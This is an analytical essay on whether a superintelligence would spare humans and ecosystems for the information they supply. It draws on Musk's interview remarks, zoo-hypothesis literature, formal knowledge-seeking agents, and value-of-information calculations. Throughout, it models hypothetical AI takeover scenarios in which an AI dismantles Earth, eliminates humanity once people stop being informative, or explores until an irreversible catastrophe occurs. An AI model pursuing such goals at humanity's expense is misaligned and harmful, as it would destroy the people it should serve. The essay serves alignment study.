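# Whether a superintelligence would preserve people and ecosystems for the information they supply

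## The argument that an AI would keep us for what it can learn from us

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human or human organisation at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, and writers on the subject disagree about whether people would survive it. One hopeful argument is that it would preserve humans, their cultures, and Earth's other species and ecosystems because they are a continuing source of facts, ideas and unexpected behaviour. It would have less to learn from if it replaced them with uniform machinery, so it would have a reason to keep them even if it were neither kind nor obedient. Critics answer that records, simulations or the AI's own thinking would supply the same information using fewer resources, or that the AI would keep people in a state they would not want.

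Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, gave the clearest recent statement of the hopeful view in February 2026. In *Elon Musk*, a long interview recorded with John Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why xAI's model, Grok, would care about human consciousness at all. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and he thinks it foolish to assume that anyone could control it then, so his hope rests on its goals. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with that mission would be curious about everything in the universe, including where humanity goes next. He likes Mars but considers Earth more interesting, because Mars is mostly rocks.

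He then argued that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, and the robots would all be alike. But the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity" and would never see how humanity might have developed.

Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. When Musk said that we are at least more interesting than rocks, Patel replied that we are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into. The robots would not have to be identical either, since an AI could make a million varieties of them. Patel also pointed out that humans, in trying to understand the universe, have not expanded the range of chimpanzees. Musk conceded that his claims were probabilities and that he could not promise Grok would keep to its mission. He also said he would tell Grok not to forget about expanding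 human consciousness. That is a different plan, since an AI taught to care about people would not need a reason based on information to keep them.

The 2023 version of the argument was less developed. Rachel Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reported an online talk in which Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He compared humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, which he thought were less interesting even when taken together. The 2026 version keeps the comparison with rocks and adds a cost, which is the more useful part of the argument.

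### The same idea about aliens

Astronomers applied this reasoning to extraterrestrials long before anyone applied it to AI. They wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found a sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that has had ample time to produce them. John Ball (1973), in *The Zoo Hypothesis*, suggested that aliens have set the Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. The radio astronomer Frank Drake said that in Ball's explanation, humanity is a source of wonder and perhaps amusement, and aliens watch us the way naturalists watch wildlife from a blind. Drake listed separately the idea that an ethic forbids interference, and observed that human history gives it no support. An explanation based on interest therefore has the advantage of not requiring aliens to have scruples.

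Martyn Fogg proposed the "interdict hypothesis" in *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction among the First Galactic Civilizations* (1987). Under this hypothesis, advanced civilisations leave inhabited planets alone because knowledge is what they still lack, and a living planet left to itself keeps producing it.

William Lane develops this argument most fully in *Self-Preservation and Information*. He starts from the claim that any intelligent agent, whatever its ultimate goal, will also want to survive and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. He then considers which resources are worth crossing interstellar space for. Information is a good candidate because it compresses well and is easy to send, whereas hauling matter between stars would take more resources than mining or making it at home. A planet with its own geology, biology and culture could almost always supply something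 new, even to a far more advanced visitor, which gives the visitor a reason not to destroy it at once.

Lane's aliens do not destroy the planet at once, but they do destroy it when its technology has advanced so far that the danger outweighs the value of the information. Until then they watch in secret, partly because contact would make a culture less distinctive and so less informative. They reduce whatever they find valuable to its information content and send that home.

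Two steps in this reasoning do not carry over well to an AI built on Earth. Lane's visitors have no use for our matter because they would have to transport it, but for a terrestrial AI the Earth's crust, water and sunlight are the nearest supplies. The visitors also arrive knowing nothing of life here, so everything about the biosphere may be new to them, whereas an AI trained on human writing starts with much of what humans have written down. The argument is stronger for the AI in another respect, because it knows of no other living planet. Each additional living planet should teach a civilisation less, so one with thousands to choose from would lose little if one were destroyed.

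Duncan Forgan (2011) explains in *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* that the zoo hypothesis requires uniform motives, so every alien civilisation in range must evolve towards similar standards, perhaps under the influence of a dominant first one. Lane avoids this requirement by supposing that only one advanced civilisation is active in a region at a time. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that there is a single superintelligence, or several that all value information and reach the same verdict about us, since one powerful exception could be enough to end the arrangement.

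### What a living source supplies

A "source" here means anything an AI could learn from, such as a person, a culture, a species or an ecosystem. Sources supply quite different kinds of information, and Musk's phrase "the information associated with humanity" covers all these kinds without distinguishing between them.

Some of this information consists of contingent facts, which cannot be derived by reasoning and have to be observed. Examples are the genes of a given beetle and the vocabulary of a language with forty speakers. Evolution and history have already produced these facts, and Lane is referring to them when he calls the biosphere a storehouse.

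Sources also supply ideas that a good enough thinker could in principle have worked out alone. Lane's example is Velcro, which the Swiss engineer George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat. Lane suggests that a planet without hooked seeds might never have had an equivalent. That may be true, but the design depends on geometry and materials, so an engineer who had never seen a burdock could have arrived at it. That engineer would still have to look at a real burdock seed to learn its shape.

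The argument also covers information that people and ecosystems have yet to produce. Lane compares an inhabited planet to a "producing well" and imagines a study lasting two thousand years, which a long-lived civilisation might consider brief. Musk's wish to see how humanity develops is also an interest in future information.

The distinctions matter because each sort of information has a different substitute, meaning something that yields the same information without the living source. The obvious substitute for contingent facts is a record, which is a stored measurement such as a genome sequence or a brain scan. Once an AI has stored the beetle's genome, the beetle's genes are no longer a reason to keep the beetle, though it may have other properties that nobody thought to measure. The substitute for computable ideas is internal search, in which the AI produces new ideas by computation,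 without new observations of the world. Future behaviour is harder to replace because no record contains it. The AI would need a simulation, which is a computation that imitates how the source behaves, and the simulation would have to be accurate about things that have not yet happened. Of Musk's two losses, the information we already embody therefore looks easier to save without us than the chance to see our future.

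Learning is usually measured by information gain, which is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs, in bits. An observation that settles which of eight equally likely possibilities is true yields three bits. An agent can fail to predict something and still learn nothing from it. If it already knows that a coin is fair, it can watch any number of flips, fail to predict half of them, and know nothing more about how the coin behaves. Unpredictability with nothing in it to learn is noise. For Musk's claim that people are interesting to hold, people must therefore be more than hard to predict, and their surprises must contain something that an AI could learn from and had not already learnt.

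### Information as an end and as a means

Musk has in mind an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake, whereas Lane's argument mostly concerns agents that seek knowledge because it helps them achieve other goals. Lane borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a computer whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would resist being switched off, try to control as much matter as it could, and seek knowledge, since all three would help it make more paper clips.

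The value to an AI of facts about people and ecosystems depends on how it would use them. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it acts. Information can take many bits to record and still have no value in this sense. If the complete song repertoire of every warbler in Europe would not change a single decision about making paper clips, a paper-clip machine has no reason to use resources to learn it. Lane replies that discoveries often turn out to be useful in unrelated fields, so a capable agent would do well to collect information with no immediate use. This is a fair point about option value, the extra value of delaying an irreversible act while the agent may still learn something relevant. But it gets weaker as the AI becomes better at judging in advance what it will need.

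An AI that wants knowledge for its own sake could have a reason to keep warblers even if it had no practical use for them. It may well find living things fascinating, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long predicted of curious machines. But people would compete for its attention with everything else it is curious about. What happens to us could also depend on the exact wording of its goal. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Musk shifts between understanding the universe and observing interesting things. If the aim is understanding, a simpler universe is easier to understand, and the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer when the answer is "nowhere".

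### The premises and the test

The whole argument needs five premises.

1. The AI wants information. "Wants" here means only that it will give up other things to get it.
2. People and ecosystems supply information of the sort it wants.
3. No substitute is as good for the price.
4. The gain from keeping people and ecosystems exceeds the cost of sparing them.
5. Keeping them for this reason means keeping them in a good state.

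The first four must be true for people to survive, but a future they would welcome also requires the fifth, which Musk says little to defend. Mowshowitz asks whether anyone would enjoy belonging to a humanity that an AI had optimised for its own interest. Shin makes the same point with Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive and tortures them.

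The five premises are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the first four together about 41 per cent and all five about 33 per cent. If a premise is false, information is not what saves us, but an AI might still have some other reason to leave people alone.

Premises 3 and 4 come down to a single comparison. Let $V_o$ be the value to the AI of the information it gets from the living original and $C_o$ the cost of keeping that original, and let $V_s$ and $C_s$ be the same quantities for the best available substitute. The AI keeps the original, for the sake of information, only if

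$$V_o - V_s > C_o - C_s.$$

For an AI to keep the original, the extra value of the information it supplies over the best substitute must exceed the extra burden of keeping it instead of that substitute. Both are measured in units of whatever the AI cares about. The burden of keeping the original includes the land and energy it takes up, any risk that people will interfere with the AI's plans, and the best other use the AI could make of the same matter. Patel's objection falls under the last item, because by leaving us as we are, the AI gives up whatever more interesting thing it could turn us into.

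Some invented numbers show what goes wrong with Musk's comparison.

| What the AI keeps | Information value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Records and simulations | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Living people and ecosystems | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The living world comes out 69 units ahead of bare rock, and an AI with only those two choices would certainly keep it. But it comes out 20 units behind records and simulations, even though it is still the most informative item in the table. Musk's comparison could therefore be correct without showing that an AI would keep us, because no AI able to dismantle a civilisation would be limited to choosing between the civilisation and bare rock. Mowshowitz argues more generally that one has to consider what the AI would find best and compare people with every alternative open to it. Musk's other comparison, with a few more identical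 robots, has the same fault, because an AI that values variety could build robots that differ.

Different numbers can also support Musk's argument. Suppose the AI gives up only 8 units by sparing the Earth instead of 30, because it has the rest of the solar system to work with. The original then comes out at 92 and beats the substitute by 2. Or suppose the AI still gives up 30 units by sparing the Earth, but simulations good enough to reach 95 use 40 units to run. The substitute falls to 55 and the original wins easily. It would win even if it supplied no extra information, because the Earth does its own computing, while a simulation needs computing resources from the AI. Musk's strongest point is therefore his remark about the minuscule gain in robots. If the AI really would give up that little by sparing us, a small informational advantage over the best substitute would be enough.

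The comparison applies to individual people and ecosystems as well as to all of them together. An AI might find it worthwhile to keep the first hundred thousand people but learn very little from the eight-billionth, or it might keep one rainforest and clear the rest. The comparison also applies again at every later date. An AI can't scan a beetle that no longer exists, so if it planned to rely on records, it would have to keep the originals at least until it had finished measuring them. After that, the originals would provide less new information, while their land might become more valuable to the AI as it found other uses for it.

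## What an AI built to seek knowledge would do

An AI that seeks knowledge for its own sake needs a measure of how much it has learned, and the choice of measure affects how long it would stay interested in people. Researchers have proposed several measures precise enough to program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) compare the main ones in *Position*.

### Rarity, surprise and the noisy television

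The simplest measure is rarity. An agent (here, any system that chooses actions and receives observations) counts how often it has met each thing and prefers what it has met least. If it can reach everything, it ends up visiting everything equally often and then stops learning. If there is too much to visit, its behaviour depends on what it treats as the same thing, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out. It would find humans very common if it treated them all as the same thing, but would find each one unique if it told them apart. Rarity also doesn't favour the present state of the world. An Earth without people would score well on this measure because the agent has never observed one.

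Another measure is prediction error. The agent tries to predict what it will see and earns reward when it predicts badly. This works well while the errors come from ignorance, but errors can also come from noise, and study can't reduce those. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent rewarded for its own errors will keep watching a television that shows only static.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues showed that randomness can distract an agent built to seek surprises. They rewarded agents only for prediction error, with no points for winning, and the agents still learned to play many video games. They then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly, because they could get surprises without going anywhere. Later that year, Burda and others published a partial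 remedy, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network applied to whatever it sees. The same input always gives the same output, so the error shrinks with practice. Other researchers train several models and send the agent where the models' predictions disagree. Once the models have seen enough static, they all predict its average, so static stops attracting the agent.

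An AI that valued raw prediction error would have little need for people, because a random number generator is harder to predict than any person and uses almost no resources to run.

### Two agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent without reward, whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about that world and updates the probabilities as it makes observations. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published a second version that responds quite differently to noise.

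Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the formulas for both. In slightly simplified notation, let $\nu$ be a hypothesis, $w_\nu$ the agent's current probability that it is true, and $\nu(e)$ the probability it assigns to a sequence of observations $e$ if the agent follows a certain plan. The agent's overall prediction averages over the hypotheses, so $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$. The original agent picks the plan with the highest entropy, which is the average surprise of what it will see:

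$$V_H = -\sum_e \xi(e)\,\log_2 \xi(e).$$

The later agent picks the plan with the highest expected information gain:

$$V_I = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The fraction in the second formula compares what one hypothesis predicts with what the agent as a whole predicts. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the plan scores zero, however unpredictable the result. A plan scores well only when the hypotheses disagree, because the result will then support some of them more than others.

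A little algebra connects the two:

$$V_H = V_I + \sum_\nu w_\nu\,H(\nu),$$

where $H(\nu)$ is the surprise that would remain if the agent knew that $\nu$ was true. That last term is the noise. The entropy-seeking agent counts it as part of its goal and the information-seeking agent does not.

Suppose an agent can either look at a screen whose single pixel is black or white at random, or open a box containing a beetle of one of two equally likely species. The entropy-seeker gets one bit every time it looks at the pixel, and one bit the first time it opens the box. The information-seeker also gets one bit from first opening the box, but nothing from the pixel. After that, neither agent gets anything more from the box, and the entropy-seeker goes back to the pixel. In a world without randomness, the noise term is zero and the two agents behave identically, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement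 Learning* (2016) notes.

Orseau admitted the fault in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said his original agent suits only deterministic worlds, and in a noisy one it "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He thought the new agent would not dwell too long on any one source. It might explore elsewhere and come back later, which would be fairly good for the source.

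He also argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge as it can fake reward. A reward-seeking agent may seize control of whatever delivers its reward, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by planting facts for itself to find, since it already knows them. This helps Musk's argument, because a knowledge-seeker must get its information from something it does not already understand. However, that source could be within the AI itself. Orseau's agents are idealisations that foresee every consequence of every hypothesis, whereas a real AI can learn by running a program whose output it does not know in advance.

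*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) is the closest thing to a formal version of Musk's claim. It proves that its agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, where the observations stay the same whatever the agent does, so there is nothing left to learn. A universe converted entirely into identical robots would be close to such a trap. But an AI could dismantle the Earth and still have the rest of the universe to study, so the theorem does not protect the Earth in particular. The agent's only reason to preserve the Earth would be the information it still expects to get there.

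That expectation can delay destruction without preventing it. Suppose watching a colony of animals yields 1 bit a year and dissecting them all yields 50 bits at once. The agents Leike and Hutter describe add up information over a finite lifetime, so one with a hundred years left does best by watching for ninety-nine and dissecting in the last. But Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, so in the long run it might know what dissection would reveal and have no reason to do it. How long that takes depends on the world and on the agent's initial beliefs.

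### What a coin can teach

A coin of unknown bias shows how quickly a simple source of information runs out. Suppose the agent at first considers every bias equally likely, from always tails to always heads. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a formula for how much each flip changes such an agent's beliefs. The first flip yields $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

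The entropy of that first flip is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, because the agent considers heads and tails equally likely. So 0.19 nats of it is information and the other 0.5 is noise.

Later flips give less information about the coin's bias. After ten flips, the next one yields about 0.039 nats on average, and after a hundred, about 0.005. For large $n$, the next flip after $n$ flips yields about $1/(2n)$ nats. The total is about 1.9 nats after a hundred flips and about 6.5 after a million. If the coin is already known to be fair, all 0.69 nats of every flip are noise.

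The agent never finishes learning about the coin, because the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1 and the agent can always estimate it to another decimal place. But Cohen and colleagues note that an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite has only a finite amount to learn over its lifetime. They use this to show that some curious agents explore less and less, until they almost never explore. Such an agent will eventually have almost nothing left to learn from people or anything else.

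### What a richer source can teach

People have more than one unknown property. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) worked out how the amount to be learned depends on the kind of source. They define predictive information as how much a data stream's past reveals about its future. This excludes noise, because past noise doesn't help predict future noise.

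They find three possibilities as the observations accumulate. Predictive information can stop growing altogether, as it does for a clock, where an observer who knows the phase knows everything. It can grow as a logarithm, which happens when the source follows rules with a fixed number of unknown parameters. With $K$ parameters and $N$ observations, the total grows as

$$\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

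The coin is the case $K = 1$. Predictive information can also grow as a power of $N$ with an exponent below 1, such as $\sqrt N$, when no finite list of parameters describes the source and longer observation keeps revealing finer structure.

Bialek and colleagues illustrated all three with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, a single fixed rule linked each spin to its neighbour, and a long stretch of spins provided no more information than a short one. In the second, the strength of that link changed every 400,000 spins, so there was always a current value to estimate, and the information grew with the logarithm of the stretch's length. The third also had weaker links between distant spins, detectable only over longer stretches, and the information grew as a power law.

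The next table uses their formula for two sources with finitely many parameters and an invented power law, $\sqrt N$ bits, for a third.

| Observations | 1 parameter | 1,000 parameters | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| One trillion | 20 bits | 20,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The power-law source has supplied less useful information than the thousand-parameter source after a million observations, but far more after a trillion. By then, though, each further observation adds only about half a millionth of a bit. Bialek and colleagues prove that the useful share of everything observed always shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, which they call a law of diminishing returns.

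The exponent determines how fast the returns diminish. If the total grew as $N^{0.95}$ instead of $N^{0.5}$, the trillionth observation would still add about a quarter of a bit.

Some evidence suggests that human writing, at least, belongs in the power-law class. Bialek and colleagues saw hints of this, and *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* finds the same behaviour in Claude Shannon's experiment in which people tried to guess English text. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, tested this with large language models. They cut passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919 into halves, and measured how much better a model predicted the second half when it had seen the first. The information shared between the halves grew as a power law as passages lengthened to thousands of tokens (the word fragments these models read).

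The exponent is much less certain. An early study that Chen and colleagues cite put it near 0.5, using sequences of up to 100 characters, and a later one that used compression programs put it near 0.95 over millions of tokens. Chen and colleagues think the higher figure is probably too high and that their own methods probably underestimate the exponent. This range leaves open whether an AI would have reason to preserve authors for their information, because it includes both a source that supplies almost nothing new after a trillion observations and one that still supplies a lot.

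A power law within a text also doesn't establish a power law for humanity, because much of what the first half of a novel reveals about the second half is particular to that novel, such as who has married whom. An ecosystem supplies no single stream of data to measure in the same way. Without such a measurement, it seems reasonable to judge that the biosphere is among the richer sources, because it contains many species that affect one another in many ways.

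### New people as new coins

Both formulas describe an observer learning about a source whose rules do not change. But people and ecosystems keep producing new individuals and, over longer periods, new species. A better comparison might be a mint that never stops making coins, each with its own bias.

If the mint makes every bias equally often, an agent that flips each coin a hundred times learns about 1.9 nats from every new coin, even once it understands the mint perfectly. If nearly all the coins instead have a bias close to 60 per cent heads, an agent that knows this learns much less from each one. Similarly, how much an AI would learn from the eight-billionth person depends on how much that person differs from what it would have predicted from the others.

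A further difficulty is that information gain measures what the agent learns about its hypotheses, and the agent's designers have to decide what those hypotheses are about. If they are about individual coins, each new coin gives the agent something to learn. If they are only about the mint, then once the agent knows how the mint works, the formula treats the next coin's bias as noise and gives no value to learning it.

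An AI built to understand the general laws of human life could in the same way treat an individual biography as noise, while an AI built to know the history of the world would not. Musk has said he wants both to understand the universe, which is closer to the first goal, and to see where humanity goes, which is closer to the second and gives individual people much better prospects.

### Schmidhuber's prediction

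Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990. In talks and interviews he has predicted that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation until they fully understand them. He expects them then to lose interest and turn mostly to one another, much as people are mainly interested in other people. He also expects most of them to move into space, where there is far more energy and material than on Earth, and thinks their lack of interest in us will be our best protection.

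The prediction follows from his theory of curiosity, in which the reward is compression progress. A learner stores its observations in as few bits as possible, counting the bits for its theory and for whatever the theory fails to predict. Suppose a record takes a million bits to store, and the learner finds a theory that takes 20,000 bits to write down and reduces the rest of the record to 600,000. The total falls to 620,000 bits, so the progress is 380,000 bits. Reading the same record again gives no further reward, and pure static never gives any, because no theory can shorten it.

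Schmidhuber describes the history of science in these terms in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. Kepler compressed many observations of planets by noticing that their orbits were ellipses. Newton compressed them further, together with the behaviour of falling objects, and Einstein then explained the deviations from Newton's theory. By this standard, life on Earth should interest an AI for a long time, since it has a lot of structure that nobody has explained yet. But any fixed body of data can be compressed only so far, and an AI whose interest depends on compressing it further would lose interest once it stopped making progress.

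Under the theory, much of the progress could also happen without living people. Einstein made progress by explaining the deviations that were already on record. An AI that valued compression could likewise keep finding new patterns in data it had already collected, and would need living people only when it could find no more.

An AI built to seek knowledge would need a way to tell when it had finished learning. A closely related problem is how an agent should decide where to direct its effort, since information gain and compression progress measure learning only after it has happened. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress, based on past progress. If an agent has recently learned several things about an object, it probably has more to learn from it.

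To study how well an agent can forecast future discoveries, Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest program that can produce a given string of data within a limited number of steps. As the limit rises, shorter programs become usable, and each sudden drop in length corresponds to the discovery of a pattern. The agent has seen the drops so far and has to guess whether there will be another. They conclude that past progress can in theory help predict future discovery, but how reliably it does so depends heavily on what kinds of objects the world contains.

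Their framework also shows how an AI could get bored too early. The computing time needed to reach a drop can increase with the complexity of the pattern faster than any function a computer can calculate, so there may be another discovery to make even after a long stretch without any. An AI that stopped watching people too early could start again if they were still there.

Current systems might not judge interest this way. Some researchers ask a language model which tasks look interesting, since it has learned human ideas of what is worth doing from its training data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works for now but doubt that it will last, because humans and AIs may not be able to learn from the same things. An AI that kept the human idea of interest would presumably find people interesting for much longer than one that measured its own progress, but its makers would then be relying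 on human taste rather than on curiosity.

An AI's boredom with people isn't enough to support Schmidhuber's conclusion that we would be safe. Once people have nothing left to teach it, the AI gains no information by sparing them, so it will spare them only if some other reason outweighs what it gives up by doing so. An AI that has lost interest in us would not experiment on us to learn more, but it could still take the land we live on if it wanted it.

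### When exploring does permanent damage

Looking at something is often harmless, but exploration also includes trying actions to see what they do, and some actions cannot be undone. The theorem that gives Cohen and colleagues' paper its title is about agents that seek reward and have to explore to find it. These agents must meet a strong requirement called asymptotic optimality, which means that in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it is in.

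They also assume that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning the agent never reaches a situation in which it receives nearly the maximum reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent might find such a place and have no need to explore further. The assumption is fairly mild, and the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had already designed have the same problem without it.

To meet the guarantee, the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button fifty times and gained nothing. In some possible world that has been identical to this one so far, the fifty-first press brings maximum reward for ever. An agent that never pressed the button again would do badly in that world and break the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to every later press and to any longer sequence of actions that a program could specify.

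Suppose that one of these sequences has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing some irreversible event each time. The agent then has at most a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the event through a hundred attempts, and less than a 1 per cent chance through five hundred. Over unlimited attempts, the chance falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that every event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it.

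The event they have in mind is the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act, so they call it incapacitated. But the proof works for any event, including the death of the last human. If an agent with this guarantee ran for ever, either humanity would die out or the agent would lose the ability to cause that. It might lose the ability because people had found a reliable defence, or because it had already wrecked itself in some other experiment.

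A better measure of curiosity does not remove the danger. Two of the agents that the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, choose their experiments by expected information gain, the measure that solves the noisy TV problem. But they must still satisfy the guarantee about reward, which makes them keep testing. The agent of Orseau and colleagues has no reward to seek, so it can weigh a possible trap against everything it could learn by avoiding it.

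The theorem doesn't show that a curious superintelligence would kill everyone. It describes what happens over unlimited time and gives no date. It also doesn't show that the agent would find people especially interesting, since the guarantee applies equally to pressing buttons. Most importantly, a superintelligence would have to satisfy the guarantee only if somebody built it to. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them used to wonder as a boy whether he could fly if he leapt from somewhere high enough. He did not jump, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

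AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best use of its beliefs in deciding whether to explore, can show similar good sense. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one action always earns half a point, while another earns nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and a full point after that. The agent tries the uncertain action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it gives the action at most a 1 in 103 chance of ever earning a point, and trying again is never worthwhile after that. An AI like this would leave humanity alone if it thought the experiment too risky, but only if it counted the loss of humanity as bad.

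Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. This gives it a reason to keep a human mentor around for information, but the reason weakens as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee consulting the mentor falls to zero.

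## What information is worth to an AI with some other goal

Most goals an AI could have are not about knowledge. An AI built to make paper clips, cure diseases or run a company at a profit would seek information only where it helped with that goal. Decision theorists can calculate how much it helps, and one more source often adds very little, even when all the sources together are worth a great deal.

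### Information that changes a decision

A formula makes the value of information exact. If $a$ is an action, $x$ is what the agent might learn and $U$ is how well things turn out by its own standard, then

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, x)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a).$$

The first term is the average result when the agent picks the best action for each thing it might learn. The second is the result of the best action it can pick without learning anything.

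Suppose a paper-clip AI has to choose between two factory designs. The familiar design makes 100 clips a second. The new one makes 150 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, which is 84 on average, so without more information the AI builds the familiar one. If a test that used no resources could reveal how the new design performs, the AI would build the new design only if it made 150. It would then get 150 in 40 per cent of cases and 100 in the rest, or 120 on average, so the test is worth 20 clips a second.

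If the new design makes 95 at best, the test still yields 0.97 bits. But the AI builds the familiar design whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

For an ideal agent, free information never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have without it. If learning takes time or materials, the agent has to subtract their value from the value of the information, so information worth 20 isn't worth getting if it uses resources worth 25.

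Anyone who argues that such an AI would keep people for their information therefore has to name a decision that the information could change. One is how to deal with people themselves, since an AI that isn't yet in full control needs to know what they will do. But that information matters only while people can interfere, and removing them would make it unnecessary. Another is how to prepare for aliens, which would stay relevant for longer. An AI that expected to meet other evolved minds might want to study the ones on Earth.

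### Exploring only as a means

An agent that cares about results still has to decide how often to try something new. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* describes this as a choice between exploitation (taking actions with known benefits) and exploration (trying new actions in case they are better). Researchers usually study it with a "bandit" problem, named after casino slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

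Suppose one slot machine always pays 5 a pull. There are also many untested machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10 on every pull and a 90 per cent chance of never paying. One pull is enough to find out which kind a machine is. The first pull of an untested machine pays 1 on average, which is 4 less than the known machine pays. But it also gives a 10 per cent chance of an extra 5 on every later pull. Exploring is therefore worthwhile with ten or more pulls left, but not with eight or fewer.

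Patience has a similar effect. An agent that plays for ever, and values each pull's payment 10 per cent less than the one before, will try any machine with at least a 9.1 per cent chance of being good. If it discounts by only 0.1 per cent a pull, it will try any machine with at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Either agent stops exploring once it finds a machine that pays 10, if it knows that no machine pays more.

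The same paper proposes that boredom is a signal that manages this trade-off in living things, and that seeking information is so basic to learning that it may have become valuable in itself. This might suggest any intelligent agent would get bored with uniformity and want the variety that people and ecosystems supply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this inference in his 2009 essay "In Praise of Boredom". Much of the essay is about human tastes. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, we should never get bored of breathing or thinking, but we should get bored of replaying the same level of a computer game. Yudkowsky argued that evolution made us want novelty because exploring was useful, and that we now want it for its own sake.

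A paper-clip maker would have no such taste. Yudkowsky expected it to do a lot of research at first, while using the best method it had found so far. As its discoveries became smaller, it would do less research, until almost all its effort went into making paper clips the same way forever. It might not need to explore by trial and error if it could find better methods by thinking.

Even an AI that valued novelty might not define it as we do. Yudkowsky imagined aliens with a stricter idea of what counts as new, who look at one day in one person's life and ignore everyone else's.

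Critics of the essay are right that efficient agents behave as if bored when they have searched only a small part of what is possible, but this leaves open how long the search lasts. Suppose an AI spends some of its steps learning and the rest producing, and its output per step depends on how long it spent learning. The table shows the amount of learning that maximises total output. In the first row, output per step approaches a ceiling, and each thousand steps of learning closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap. In the second row, output per step grows logarithmically with the time spent learning, without a ceiling.

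| How output improves | Learning steps in a life of one million | Learning steps in a life of one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | 6,900 | 20,700 |
| Without a ceiling | 81,000 | 39 billion |

If there is a ceiling on how good the AI's methods can get, an AI that lives a million times longer should do only three times as much learning. It should do almost half a million times as much if there is no ceiling, although learning then falls from 8 per cent of its life to 4 per cent. So Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on whether there is a best possible method. For paper clips there presumably is, because physics limits how many clips anyone can make from a given amount of metal and energy. A goal such as proving as many interesting theorems as possible may have no such limit.

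The conclusion also depends on the world staying the same. Suppose somebody resets an untested machine every thousand pulls, again with a 10 per cent chance that it pays 10. Testing it once after each reset then loses 4 on average and gains about 500, so the agent should keep testing it for ever. This is the strongest argument for keeping a living source as well as a record of it, because the source keeps changing after the record ends. But the agent needs to test only once every thousand pulls, and only because the changes affect its payments.

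### Waiting before an irreversible choice

An AI may not yet know which information it will need. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible act, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

Suppose an AI could clear a forest and use the land for something worth 10 by its own standard. The forest has a 5 per cent chance of containing something worth 100, and the AI will find out if it waits. If the forest contains nothing useful, the AI can still clear it, but will get only 9 because of the delay.

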